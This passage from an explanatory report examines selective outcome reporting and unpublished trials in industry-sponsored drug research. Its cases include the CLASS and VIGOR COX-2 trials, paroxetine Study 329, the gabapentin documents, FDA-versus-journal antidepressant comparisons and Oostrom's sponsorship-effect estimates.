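The omission in CLASS was arguably worse than the one in VIGOR, where the missing events would have only somewhat strengthened an existing warning. The CLASS authors could legitimately have added a six-month analysis to the full results. By presenting it alone, they withheld results that undermined their conclusion. They also gave a broader outcome more prominence than the protocol had.

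Both companies gave the data to the FDA. Searle submitted the full CLASS results in June 2000, three months before the article appeared, and Merck reported the three heart attacks in August. In February 2001, the FDA posted a review showing all 20 heart attacks. James Wright, an expert witness for law firms in the Vioxx litigation, told CMAJ that the *New England Journal of Medicine* should have reacted then.

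Doctors who read only the journals also missed other harms. The Therapeutics Initiative's *COX-2 inhibitors update* (2002) found that both articles concentrated on the stomach and left out other serious adverse events. The FDA's data showed that these events were more frequent on the new drugs than on the older ones. Patients on celecoxib had 11.6 serious events per 100 patient-years, compared with 10.3 on diclofenac and 10.6 on ibuprofen, a small difference that could easily be due to chance.

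### Longer trials and PRECISION

A placebo trial called APPROVe eventually settled the question about rofecoxib. Merck was testing whether the drug could prevent growths in the colon. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports 46 serious clotting events on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. A protective effect of naproxen could not explain this difference, because nobody in the comparison group was taking naproxen. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004.

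The difference in APPROVe became significant only after 18 months, but this does not mean that the drug was safe until then. Patients in VIGOR took their drugs for about eight months on average, and the excess of clotting events was already clear. These events were about as frequent in APPROVe, but the trial was much smaller, so it took longer for enough of them to accumulate. A six-month trial of that size could easily have shown no significant difference.

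Pfizer stopped a similar colon trial of celecoxib in December 2004 because patients on the drug had more heart and circulatory problems (Nissen, 2006, *ADAPT*). The FDA then asked for a long trial of the drug's heart risk (FDA, 2014, *Nonsteroidal anti inflammatory drugs and cardiovascular thrombotic risk*). That trial, PRECISION, compared celecoxib with ibuprofen and naproxen in about 24,000 people with arthritis and a raised risk of heart disease. Its results, published in 2016, showed that celecoxib was non-inferior to both drugs for heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular causes.

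Critics objected that the doses in PRECISION were unequal. Most of the patients had osteoarthritis and could receive no more than 200 mg of celecoxib a day, the approved limit for that condition and a quarter of the dose in CLASS. Doctors had more freedom to raise the doses of ibuprofen and naproxen. The trial therefore compared a modest dose of celecoxib with fuller doses of the other two drugs, which would favor celecoxib if the risk to the heart rises with the dose. The result is still useful to a doctor who prescribes 200 mg a day, but it is weak evidence about the higher doses that had caused concern.

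PRECISION also had gaps in its data that troubled an FDA advisory panel, according to the headline of Pink Sheet's *Celebrex PRECISION Trial*. If any patients stopped taking their assigned drugs, that would also have made non-inferiority easier to show.

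## Choice of outcomes: paroxetine in adolescents and gabapentin

Articles on the antidepressant paroxetine and the epilepsy drug gabapentin departed much further than the CLASS article from the outcomes their sponsors had planned to measure. Researchers know this because lawsuits and a later reanalysis made the original protocols and internal reports public.

### How many chances a trial gets

If a drug does nothing, a trial that measures 20 unrelated outcomes has about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one significant difference. On average, half of these false positives will favour the sponsor's drug. The chance of at least one in the drug's favour is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.975²⁰), compared with 2.5 per cent for a trial with a single outcome.

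Real outcomes are usually related, which lowers these figures. A teenager whose mood improves will probably sleep better too, so adding a sleep score raises the chance of a false positive by less than adding an unrelated outcome would. If the 20 outcomes fell into five unrelated groups, and the outcomes within each group always agreed, the trial would have only five chances of a false positive, and the 64 per cent would fall to 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵). If all 20 always agreed, it would fall to 5 per cent.

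False positives also cluster when outcomes are correlated, because a lucky imbalance between the groups improves several related scores at once. Four significant results on four measures of mood are therefore much weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

Researchers who test many outcomes can compensate by using a stricter threshold for each one. With 20 outcomes, dividing 5 per cent by 20 gives a threshold of 0.25 per cent, which keeps the overall chance of a false positive at about 5 per cent. Like naming a single primary outcome, this works only if they fix the list of outcomes before anyone sees the results.

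### Study 329: the planned outcomes and the positive ones

SmithKline Beecham, later part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), paid for Study 329, a trial of paroxetine (Paxil) in 275 depressed adolescents aged 12 to 18. The participants took paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant) or a placebo for eight weeks. Martin Keller and his co-authors published the results in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry* in 2001 and concluded that paroxetine was generally well tolerated and effective.

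The protocol had two primary outcomes, both based on the Hamilton depression scale (HAM-D). One was the average fall in the score. The other was the share of patients who responded, meaning that their score at least halved or ended at 8 or below. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, went back to the company's data and analysed the outcomes in the protocol:

| Outcome in the protocol | Paroxetine | Imipramine | Placebo | p-value |
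|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary: fall in HAM-D score | 10.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 0.20 |
| Primary: patients who responded | 67% | 59% | 55% | 0.27 |
| Fall in depression score from an interview | 11.4 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 0.13 |
| Clinician's overall rating (lower is better) | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.16 |
| Gain in independent functioning | 14.7 | 11.6 | 9.3 | 0.39 |
| Gain in self-perception | 13.2 | 13.1 | 11.4 | 0.88 |
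| Fall in the impact of sickness | 11.4 | 13.0 | 9.9 | 0.23 |
| Responders who later relapsed | 49% | 41% | 35% | 0.44 |

None of the differences was significant. The protocol also listed predictors of response, but these were not useful without a difference between the groups.

The only significant results in the 2001 article came from four outcomes that were not in the protocol. They were the share of patients who reached a HAM-D score of 8 or less, the HAM-D item on depressed mood, the matching item from the interview, and the share of patients with one of the clinician's two best ratings. Psychiatric News Alert's *Reanalysis of JAACAP Study on Paroxetine Sparks Controversy* (2015) gives the first of these as the HAM-D total score, but the fall in the total score was a primary outcome and was not significant. All four were parts of measures already in the protocol. For example, the protocol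 also counted patients as responders if their score at least halved, and dropping that criterion turned a failed outcome into a successful one.

It is unclear when the four outcomes were introduced. According to GSK's internal report, they came from an analysis plan written about two months before researchers learned who had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of this plan but never received any. The company amended the protocol for other reasons but never to add these outcomes, and it did not submit them to the ethics board.

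If the plan existed, whoever chose the outcomes could not have known that they would favour paroxetine. The added outcomes would still have given the drug more opportunities to outperform placebo. The internal report tested 28 variables, so chance alone would produce one or two significant differences between paroxetine and placebo, and Keller and his co-authors did not correct for the number of tests.

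Readers of the article could have spotted part of the problem. Two critics pointed out in a 2003 letter to the journal, quoted in the 1boringoldman blog post *the lesson of Study 329*, that paroxetine had not significantly beaten placebo on either primary outcome. According to the blog, the article gave both results, but its main table mixed them with the other outcomes and did not mark them as primary. Only someone with the protocol could tell that the four successful outcomes had been added.

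The trial does not prove that paroxetine has no effect. Patients on the drug improved by 1.6 points more than those on placebo, and the standard errors imply a confidence interval from roughly 0.7 points worse to 3.9 points better. That interval just excludes the 4-point benefit that the protocol had called clinically meaningful, but it includes smaller benefits, so Le Noury and colleagues go slightly too far when they call the drug ineffective. Mark Olfson, a psychiatrist at Columbia University who worked on neither paper, told Psychiatric News that the evidence from all trials still supported paroxetine's class of drugs.

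### How the 2015 team recounted the harms

A sponsor also makes choices when it sorts side effects into categories. Doctors describe each problem in their own words, and staff then translate the description into a standard term. Using its own dictionary, SmithKline Beecham coded most suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability". Le Noury and colleagues recoded the descriptions with MedDRA, a dictionary the FDA and GSK now use, which has explicit terms for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. They did this without knowing which drug each patient had taken.

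| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour | Paroxetine (93) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's internal report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

New labels account for only part of the increase. Le Noury and colleagues (2015) also counted events that occurred while patients were coming off the drugs. The company had assigned those events to a later phase of the trial. Some cases required judgment, and Le Noury and colleagues identify three that others might code differently.

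Those judgments matter because the numbers are small. By a standard test, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as 5 against 1 about 20 per cent of the time, and as wide as 11 against 2 about 2 per cent of the time. Le Noury and colleagues did not test the harms statistically, because they knew of no valid way to interpret such tests. They also objected that the original team had dismissed harms as not significant, although the protocol called for simple descriptive comparisons.

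The 2001 article grouped psychiatric problems with headaches and dizziness under "nervous system", which hid another difference between paroxetine and placebo. It counted 115 such events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, a ratio of less than two to one. Without headaches and dizziness, which made up 54 of the 115 and 50 of the 65, there were 61 events on paroxetine and 15 on placebo, a ratio of about four to one. The article also left out side effects that affected fewer than 5 per cent of patients.

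Le Noury and colleagues checked the original case forms of 93 patients, mostly people who had left the trial early. About 14 per cent of the side effects for paroxetine and 13 per cent for placebo were missing from the internal report's lists, so these omissions did little to favour the drug.

Le Noury and colleagues disclose conflicts of interest of their own. David Healy had been an expert witness against GSK in cases about paroxetine, and a law firm had paid Jon Jureidini to analyse documents about Study 329. These conflicts are a reason for caution about the team's findings on harms, because coding harms involves judgment. They matter much less for the findings on benefits, because the team's efficacy figures matched those in the company's own report.

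### The authors' reply and the article's status

Keller and his co-authors replied that researchers could naturally do better after 15 years of refinements in analysing side effects, and that this was not a valid criticism of the original work. They called the word "misreported" "pejorative and wrong", according to Psychiatric News Alert. Their argument is a reasonable defence of the old dictionary for coding side effects, but not of the handling of outcomes, which the 2015 team judged by the company's own protocol from the 1990s. GSK maintained that the article reflected the investigators' honest views.

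In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges. According to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025), these included unlawful promotion of paroxetine for adolescents and an allegation that the company had helped prepare and publish a misleading article on Study 329.

The journal took no action on the article until 30 September 2025, when it published an expression of concern. Three weeks earlier a lawyer, George Murgatroyd, had sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier, to force a retraction. Peter Doshi, an editor at the *BMJ*, complained that the journal did not specify its concerns in the notice.

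A judge dismissed the lawsuit in March 2026 because Murgatroyd had not shown that a journal article is a consumer product under the law he relied on. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reported in April that he could still file a revised complaint. The journal had not finished its review, and the article remained in print with the expression of concern.

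### Gabapentin: 12 articles against their protocols

The gabapentin documents show how a company handled outcomes across a series of trials. US regulators approved the drug in 1993 as an add-on treatment for epilepsy. Its maker, Parke-Davis, which Pfizer later acquired, also sponsored trials in migraine, bipolar disorder and two broad types of pain. These uses were off-label, meaning the regulator had not approved them. Doctors may prescribe a drug off-label. Companies generally may not market it for off-label uses, but they may give doctors journal articles about those uses under certain conditions.

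Patients and health insurers sued Pfizer over its marketing of gabapentin, and the case made protocols and internal research reports public. In 2009 Swaroop Vedula and three colleagues, including Lisa Bero, used these documents to check the primary outcomes in 12 published trials. According to NEJM Clinician, the primary outcomes in eight of the 12 articles differed from those set in advance.

The protocols for the 12 trials listed 21 primary outcomes. The articles omitted six of these and reported four only as secondary outcomes. They listed 28 primary outcomes, 12 of which were new.

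Five of the eight articles that reported a significant benefit from gabapentin had a changed primary outcome, but so did three of the other four articles. The number of changes therefore does not by itself show that they helped the drug. Stronger evidence comes from the trials whose internal documents showed no significant result on the planned primary outcome. The company either did not report each of these trials in full or reported it with a different primary outcome.

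Akl and Khamis cite a later comparison in which three of ten gabapentin trials had fewer randomised patients in the published article than in the internal report.

### What the company's emails show about intent

For *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases* (2012), Vedula, Goldman and colleagues searched more than 20,000 pages for the reasoning behind these articles. In its marketing documents, the company compared two ways to increase sales. It could seek approval for a new use, or it could run trials and publish the results in journals. In a 1996 document on migraine, it recommended the second option because approval would come too close to the end of the patent, and it advised publishing the results "if positive".

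One email exchange about a conference poster had the subject line "spinning Serpell", after the trial's lead investigator. The writer said that two of the five studies in a comparison made the overall picture look bad, and asked how to make it sound better than it looked on the graphs. Vedula and colleagues found spin in eight of the 12 articles. One article emphasised significant secondary outcomes after the primary outcome had failed, and another emphasised outcomes that were not in the protocol.

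Changing the primary outcome also seems to have helped trials get into journals with larger circulations. Three trials had a non-significant primary outcome in the protocol and a significant one in the article. The journals that published them had moderate circulations, generally larger than those of journals that published openly negative trials and smaller than those of journals that published consistently positive ones. The company did not control this entirely, because journals choose what they publish.

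These documents are good evidence that marketing staff wanted favourable articles and tried to influence them, but weaker evidence that they influenced the choice of outcomes. The emails that Vedula and colleagues quote concern presentation and timing, and none contains an instruction to replace a primary outcome. Vedula and colleagues accept that they cannot be certain the discussions in the documents caused the biases in the articles.

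Pfizer denied trying to mislead doctors. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Trial Data on Anti-Seizure Drug Might Have Been Manipulated*, it objected that the 2009 study grew out of a report written for litigation. Kay Dickersin, the senior author of both studies, had been an expert for the plaintiffs, and lawyers from the case co-wrote the 2012 article. Such ties could easily affect a judgment about what counts as spin. They are less likely to affect a judgment about whether an outcome in a protocol also appears in an article, which others can check. Gordh, Jensen and Kalso (2010), in *Reporting of Trials of Gabapentin*, also objected to the 2009 study, in defense of their own trial in patients with nerve injuries. Pfizer had paid $430 million in fines and penalties in 2004 for promoting off-label uses of gabapentin, according to The Pharma Letter's *Pfizer disputes NEJM findings of skewing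 data on Neurontin*.

Neither study included other companies or trials without industry funding, so they cannot show whether sponsors change outcomes more often than academics do. Vedula and colleagues point out that other research has found biased reporting in both groups.

### Surrogate and composite outcomes

A sponsor that picks a favourable outcome at the start does not need to change it later. Surrogate outcomes often make this possible, as in the hypothetical blood-pressure trial. A sponsor can also choose a composite outcome, which counts a patient if any one of several events occurs.

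Composites have a sound purpose. Deaths are rare in many trials, and combining them with other serious events lets a smaller trial detect a benefit. A composite also replaces several outcomes with one, which reduces the problem of multiple chances. But the most common event in it, often the least serious, can determine the result. In this invented heart trial, no patient has more than one event:

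| Event | New drug (1,000 patients) | Placebo (1,000 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 40 | 40 |
| Heart attack | 45 | 50 |
| Hospital stay for chest pain | 110 | 150 |
| Any of these | 195 | 240 |

The company can truthfully report that its drug significantly reduced the combined rate of death, heart attack and hospital admission by 19 per cent. Hospital admissions made up 40 of the 45 events the drug prevented, but a hurried reader might conclude that it saves lives.

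For surrogates, there is some evidence on how results vary with funding. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado calculated odds ratios for a good outcome in 509 trials, so here a ratio above 1 favours the new treatment. The ratio was 1.92 in trials with only for-profit funding and 1.32 in those with only non-profit funding. The gap was widest for surrogate outcomes in drug trials:

| Drug trials | For-profit funding | Non-profit funding |
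|---|---|---|
| Clinical outcomes | 1.55 (1.43 to 1.67) | 1.29 (1.18 to 1.43) |
| Surrogate outcomes | 4.10 (2.64 to 6.37) | 1.66 (1.11 to 2.47) |

Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado report no difference by funding for clinical outcomes in drug trials, but the two confidence intervals barely touch, so there was probably a modest difference. The surrogate figures come from 31 for-profit trials and only 11 non-profit trials, and the trials covered different drugs and diseases. Companies may have tested drugs with strong, real effects on the surrogate, such as a drug that clears a virus from the blood. The figures do not show whether patients benefited to the same degree.

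For-profit trials in this sample did not use surrogates significantly more often (26 per cent against 20 per cent). But a larger study of the same three journals, *Comparing the Clinical Trial Characteristics of Industry-Funded Trials and Non Industry-Funded Trials* (Hughes, Van Bakel and colleagues, 2024), examined 1,533 trials from 2015 to 2019 and found that industry-funded trials were more likely to have a surrogate as their primary outcome. The primary outcome was positive in 82 per cent of industry-funded trials and 54 per cent of the others, though companies may have tested more promising products.

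### Why the Cochrane ratings found no difference

The Cochrane review provides the strongest evidence against a special problem with sponsors' outcomes. It found that sponsored trials did no worse than others in standard ratings of selective outcome reporting. If companies regularly swapped outcomes and academics did not, one might expect sponsored trials to have worse ratings.

Raters can detect switched or omitted outcomes only if they have something to compare the article with. They look for outcomes that are listed in the methods section but missing from the results. If they can find a protocol or a registry entry, they also check whether its outcomes match those in the article. Many older trials had no public protocol or registry entry, so a rater with only the article could easily miss a switch made before it was written. A gabapentin article that presented a new primary outcome as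 the original one would have looked consistent. The article on Study 329 named both of its real primary outcomes and gave results for both, so a rater might have found nothing missing. A surrogate outcome that a company plans and reports faithfully also passes this check, and rightly so.

The Cochrane finding could therefore mean that sponsors report outcomes as faithfully as other researchers, or that raters miss changed outcomes in both groups' trials. Of the trials that Hughes and colleagues checked, 78 per cent of the industry-funded ones had posted results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. A changed outcome may now be easier to catch in a company's trial than in an academic one, so missing documents do not necessarily favour industry.

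## Unpublished trials of antidepressants

Selective publication means publishing favourable studies or results more often than unfavourable ones. It distorts the whole body of evidence on a drug, and reviewers' ratings miss it because reviewers can rate only the trials they find. An AI developer can mislead in a similar way by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score.

Selective publication is hard to measure because outsiders rarely know which trials are missing. Antidepressants are the best-known exception, because researchers have compared the trials published in journals with the FDA's records.

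### How researchers matched FDA files to journal articles

A company seeking FDA approval for a drug must register every trial it intends to use in its application and give the agency the protocol. After the trial, the company reports the results using the planned methods and hands over the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse. This makes it hard for the company to hide a failed trial from the FDA or switch a trial's primary outcome.

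In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues used these records to study 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. They found 74 short-term, placebo-controlled company trials with 12,564 adult patients. Erick Turner had reviewed drugs for the FDA.

The team then looked for a journal article on each trial. They matched trials to articles by drug, dose, number of patients, trial length, any rival drug and the lead investigator's name. If they found no article, they asked the company, first by telephone or email and then by certified letter with a deadline. They did not accept articles that covered several trials at once, so some of the trials they counted as unpublished had appeared in print, but only in these combined articles.

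Turner and colleagues recorded whether the FDA had judged each trial positive, negative or questionable. The judgment depended on the planned primary outcome. A typical questionable trial had failed on that outcome but succeeded on several secondary ones. The articles were harder to classify because few named a primary outcome, so Turner and colleagues used the first comparison of drug and placebo that each article reported, which is probably what a busy doctor would notice.

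### From 74 trials to 51 articles

| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51 per cent. Journal articles reported 48 of the 51 published trials as positive, or 94 per cent. Leaving out the unpublished trials accounts for about half of this increase. The FDA judged 37 of the 51 published trials positive, or 73 per cent. The rest of the increase comes from 11 unsuccessful trials whose articles presented them as successes.

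In each of those 11 trials, the drug did not significantly beat placebo on the planned primary outcome. Nine of the articles left that result out, and two gave it less prominence than a favourable result. Companies had done the same with some of the gabapentin trials, but this count covers almost every drug in a large class.

The drugs also looked more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data. Turner and colleagues measured this with an effect size, the difference between the results on drug and on placebo divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' results vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher.

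The increase from 0.31 to 0.41 also has two parts. In the FDA's data, the effect size was 0.37 for the published trials and 0.15 for the unpublished ones, so leaving out the unpublished trials raised the average from 0.31 to 0.37. The way the articles reported the published trials raised it further, to 0.41. If the standard deviation were 8 points on a depression scale (an invented but plausible figure), the apparent benefit would grow from 2.5 points to 3.3.

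The exaggeration ranged from 11 to 69 per cent across drugs, so it could also mislead a doctor choosing among them. Sertraline and fluoxetine both had an effect size of 0.26 in the FDA's data, but in the journals sertraline's was 0.42 and fluoxetine's was 0.29. Journals had published every fluoxetine trial but only 40 per cent of the sertraline trials, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*.

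Each of the 12 antidepressants still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled its trials. The share of trials that failed is also roughly what one would expect from modestly effective drugs. The median trial had about 150 patients, and about half the trials succeeded. If a drug's true effect size is 0.31, a trial with 150 patients split evenly between drug and placebo has slightly less than an even chance of a significant result.

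Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Some trials may also have been too flawed to be worth publishing. But the published and unpublished trials were about the same size, and the companies had plenty of money and staff to run them well. Turner and colleagues argue that a company owes participants a convincing public reason for not publishing.

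Because companies sponsored all 74 trials, the study cannot show whether other funders do better. Trials with other funding also go unpublished. *From case-control averages to validated subgroups* cites a count of 238 psychiatric trials funded by the non-profit Stanley Medical Research Institute. Researchers had published 86 per cent of the positive trials and 53 per cent of the negative ones. For the antidepressants, they had published 97 per cent of the positive trials and 39 per cent of the rest, including trials whose results were misrepresented in the articles. The gap is wider for the company trials, but the two groups tested different treatments. The problem also extends beyond psychiatry. *Reporting bias in medical research* found examples in 40 medical conditions.

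### Four newer antidepressants

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of their 30 trials positive, and all 15 appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, seven appeared with their unfavourable results stated openly. That is 47 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the older drugs. (The 11 per cent is 4 of 37 trials. The 2008 article gives 3 of 36, or 8 per cent, but the difference hardly matters.)

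Six of the remaining eight trials had still not been published in journals. The other two, both of desvenlafaxine, appeared only in a combined article. Neither trial had found a significant benefit on its own, and combining the FDA's figures for them gives a non-significant effect size of 0.10 (interval −0.08 to 0.28). The article used a different statistical method to handle dropouts and reported a significant benefit in its abstract. The trials' separate, non-significant results first appeared on the fifth page of its results section.

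The reporting of trials differed greatly among the four drugs. Five of the seven vilazodone trials failed, and none of those five was published in a journal. Vilazodone's effect size was 0.16 in the FDA's data and 0.28 in the journals. The two drugs approved in 2013, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, had 14 trials between them. Five failed, but all 14 appeared in journals with results that matched the FDA's.

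Across the four drugs, the effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals, an exaggeration of 0.05, which is half that for the older drugs. The exaggeration disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. But the FDA approves doses that have done well in trials, so this analysis leaves out many of the results that a company might want to hide. Because there were only four drugs, the policies of a few companies may also explain much of the improvement.

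### The same two drugs under different funders

FDA files cover trials that companies run to win approval, so they can't show how a drug performs in trials that someone else funds. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials that tested the same pair of drugs but had different funders.

One of her examples is a set of trials comparing Wyeth's venlafaxine (Effexor), introduced in 1993, with Eli Lilly's best-selling antidepressant, fluoxetine (Prozac). Effexor was more effective in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. These trials are too few to prove much by themselves, since chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 12 per cent of the time.

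Oostrom therefore combined many such pairs. Her main analysis uses 509 published double-blind trials with 1,215 treatment groups. About three quarters of the groups come from antidepressant trials and the rest from antipsychotic trials. She counted a drug as sponsored if its maker or marketer paid for the trial, if an author worked for the company or declared a tie to it, or if the data came from the company's website.

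The pattern is clearest in the head-to-head antidepressant trials, whose averages are in the online appendix. When a drug's maker was involved, the share of patients who responded was about 5 percentage points higher on that drug than on its rival, compared with about 2 points lower when the maker was not involved. Against placebo, the drug's advantage was 17 points with its maker involved and 8 points without, but the 8-point figure comes from only eight treatment groups.

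In the full analysis, drugs appeared 0.17 standard deviations more effective when sponsored (interval 0.07 to 0.27). This is about half the average advantage over a placebo or the least effective rival, which was 0.35. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective in its trial. Oostrom's 0.17 is not comparable with the exaggeration of 0.10 that Turner's team found, because her standard deviation measures how much results vary between treatment groups and theirs measures how much patients vary.

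Oostrom also found that companies test more effective drugs than governments and academics do, so the innocent explanation of the sponsorship effect is partly right. But it cannot explain why the same drug does better against the same rival when its maker funds the trial. The effect was larger (0.25) when she compared only industry-funded trials, as expected if each company's trials favour its own drug.

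The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Weighting trials by their number of patients reduces the effect to 0.10, which suggests that small trials contribute a lot to it.

Some of the effect could also come from novelty. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* (2018), a commentary on an earlier meta-analysis, notes that antidepressants looked significantly better when they were the new drug in a trial than when they were the older one. Companies tend to pay for trials while their drugs are new, as Wyeth did with Effexor. When Oostrom allowed for the time since a drug's approval, the effect fell only from 0.17 to 0.14. This adjustment does not fully account for novelty, because a drug can be several years old and still be the newer of the two in a trial.

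For antipsychotics alone, the effect was 0.09 (interval −0.03 to 0.21), which was not significantly different from zero or from the 0.22 for antidepressants. The effect is smaller than one might expect from the antipsychotic abstracts that Heres and colleagues studied, but Oostrom, like the 2009 meta-analysis of head-to-head trials, used the same measure for each trial.

Fewer antipsychotic trials than antidepressant trials may have gone unpublished. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* (Turner, Knoepflmacher and Shapley, 2012) compared the FDA's files on eight antipsychotics with journal articles and found that 20 of 24 trials had been published. Three of the four unpublished trials had not been positive, compared with five of the 20 published ones. The link between result and publication was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), but with so few trials, only a very strong link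 would have been.

### How much of the effect comes from missing trials

Oostrom also had results from 77 unpublished trials, which the earlier meta-analyses had collected from regulators, companies and registries. Among sponsored drugs, those with better results were clearly more likely to have been published in a journal. A result one standard deviation better went with a chance of publication 15 percentage points higher. For drugs without a sponsor, the difference was 3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

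She then estimated how far the sponsorship effect would fall if every trial had been available. The answer depends on how many trials are missing:

| Assumption | Fall in the sponsorship effect |
|---|---|
| The 77 known unpublished trials are the only ones missing | About 20% |
| Each of the 77 stands for four unpublished trials | About 50% |
| Every trial in the data, published or not, is one of four that funders ran | About 90% |

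The last two rows are based on a count of registered trials. Oostrom found 163 suitable antidepressant trials that researchers had registered between 2006 and 2010, and her data included results for only 23 per cent of them. This suggests there were about four trials for every one in her data.

The calculation assumes that the registry lists all trials begun after 2005, and that her data include every registered trial that will ever be published. It also assumes that sponsorship makes the same difference in the trials nobody has seen as in the 77 she had. This last assumption is uncertain, because trials that become public through a regulator or a company website may differ from those that never do. Some registered trials may also be missing only because they never recruited enough patients to finish.

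The 90 per cent figure is the least robust. Oostrom had to count each of the 77 trials 19 times to reach it, so any peculiarity in their results has a large influence. She also applied a publication rate from 2006 to 2010 to trials that go back decades. She calls the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and notes that the standard errors are large.

The antidepressant trials in the FDA's files provide a rough check. Of those 74 trials, 23 were unpublished, or about 45 for every 100 published. At that rate, Oostrom's 509 published trials would have about 230 unpublished counterparts, about three times the 77 she had, and the sponsorship effect would fall by somewhat less than half. But the FDA's files cover trials run before approval, while most of Oostrom's trials took place afterwards, when a company has no application to support and may find it easier to leave a trial unpublished.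 The true share of unpublished trials could therefore be higher.

Oostrom estimates that without the sponsorship effect, the FDA would have approved two fewer of the 30 drugs, and doctors would have written 8 to 18 per cent fewer prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. The first estimate is doubtful. The FDA sees failed trials that never reach a journal, so if the effect comes mostly from missing trials, it should have misled the agency much less than it misled doctors.

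### What the 4 per cent for trial design leaves out

Oostrom at first suspected that trial design caused the sponsorship effect, according to Drug Discovery News' *Sponsorship effect*. She later estimated that design accounted for only 4 per cent of the effect.

She predicted how well each drug would do in each trial from seven recorded features: the number of patients, the length of the trial, the dose, how ill the patients were at the start, the dropout rate, and the patients' age and sex. She then checked whether sponsored drugs had more favourable conditions. Their predicted advantage was 0.006 standard deviations, about 4 per cent of the sponsorship effect of 0.17. The confidence interval for that share runs from −38 to 45 per cent, so design could explain almost half of the effect or could even have worked against sponsors. The publication estimates come from a separate calculation,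 so the two shares need not add up to 100 per cent.

The 4 per cent also excludes some of the most important design choices. Oostrom compares a drug's results only across trials against the same rival, so, as in the meta-epidemiological studies, the choice of a weak comparator cannot contribute to the 0.17, let alone to the 4 per cent.

Oostrom's analysis also excludes the choice of outcome. For antidepressants, Oostrom used the share of patients whose depression score had at least halved after about eight weeks, whatever outcome the article emphasised. The figures come from Cipriani, Furukawa and colleagues' 2018 meta-analysis, *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment*, which favoured unpublished data wherever these conflicted with the published version. This is good practice, but it removes much of what a company could gain by switching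 outcomes. Measuring every trial at about the same point also removes much of the effect of choosing a convenient trial length.

Oostrom accounted for doses only roughly, using the initial or minimum dose. This would miss a trial in which doctors could raise the rival drug's dose too fast or, as in the main complaint about risperidone, too far. The dose was missing for 23 per cent of the treatment groups, and the share of women for 45 per cent. She filled such gaps with averages, which makes it harder to detect any effect these features had. She also lacked reliable information on side effects, so she could detect doses chosen to make a rival look hard to tolerate only if more patients dropped out or fewer improved.

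The 4 per cent estimate applies only to comparisons of the same two drugs on the same outcome. In those comparisons, recorded features such as starting dose and age don't seem to explain why the sponsor's drug does better, although the estimate is imprecise. This narrow result can't show that trial design as a whole hardly matters.

Oostrom's data suggest that the choice of comparator differs by funder. In trials of the same drug, the comparison treatments, including placebos, were on average 0.13 standard deviations less effective when the drug's maker was involved (interval 0.04 to 0.21). Oostrom concludes that sponsors test their drugs against weaker competitors.

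It is unclear how much this helped them. The sponsored drug's advantage was 0.18 standard deviations when she let the comparator vary, hardly more than the 0.17 when she kept it fixed. She doesn't treat the 0.18 as a causal estimate, and it measures only how far a drug was ahead in its own trial.

### After journals required registration

If missing trials cause much of the sponsorship effect, the effect should shrink when trials become harder to hide. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began to accept trials only if researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. A registry entry lets outsiders see that a trial exists even if its results never appear.

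The sponsorship effect was about 0.22 in trials published up to 2005 and 0.07 in later ones, a statistically significant difference. Oostrom also found an effect of 0.19 in unregistered trials and about zero in registered ones, but this difference was only marginally significant, and only 12 per cent of the treatment groups came from registered trials.

Oostrom cautions that she cannot separate registration from other changes at the time, such as shifting attitudes to openness and a 2007 US law that required many trials to report their results. The effect kept falling after that law passed. Very old trials also account for part of the contrast, since leaving out those from before 1991 lowers the overall effect from 0.17 to 0.10. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in making the reporting of newer antidepressant trials more open, but antidepressant makers had also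 faced lawsuits and critical studies, which might have changed their behaviour anyway.

The rules were also poorly enforced. Many journals that supported compulsory registration kept publishing trials that researchers had registered late or not at all. Turner and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the US government had failed to collect more than $5 billion in fines for unreported results.

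## Statin trials and the case that sponsors' results are sound

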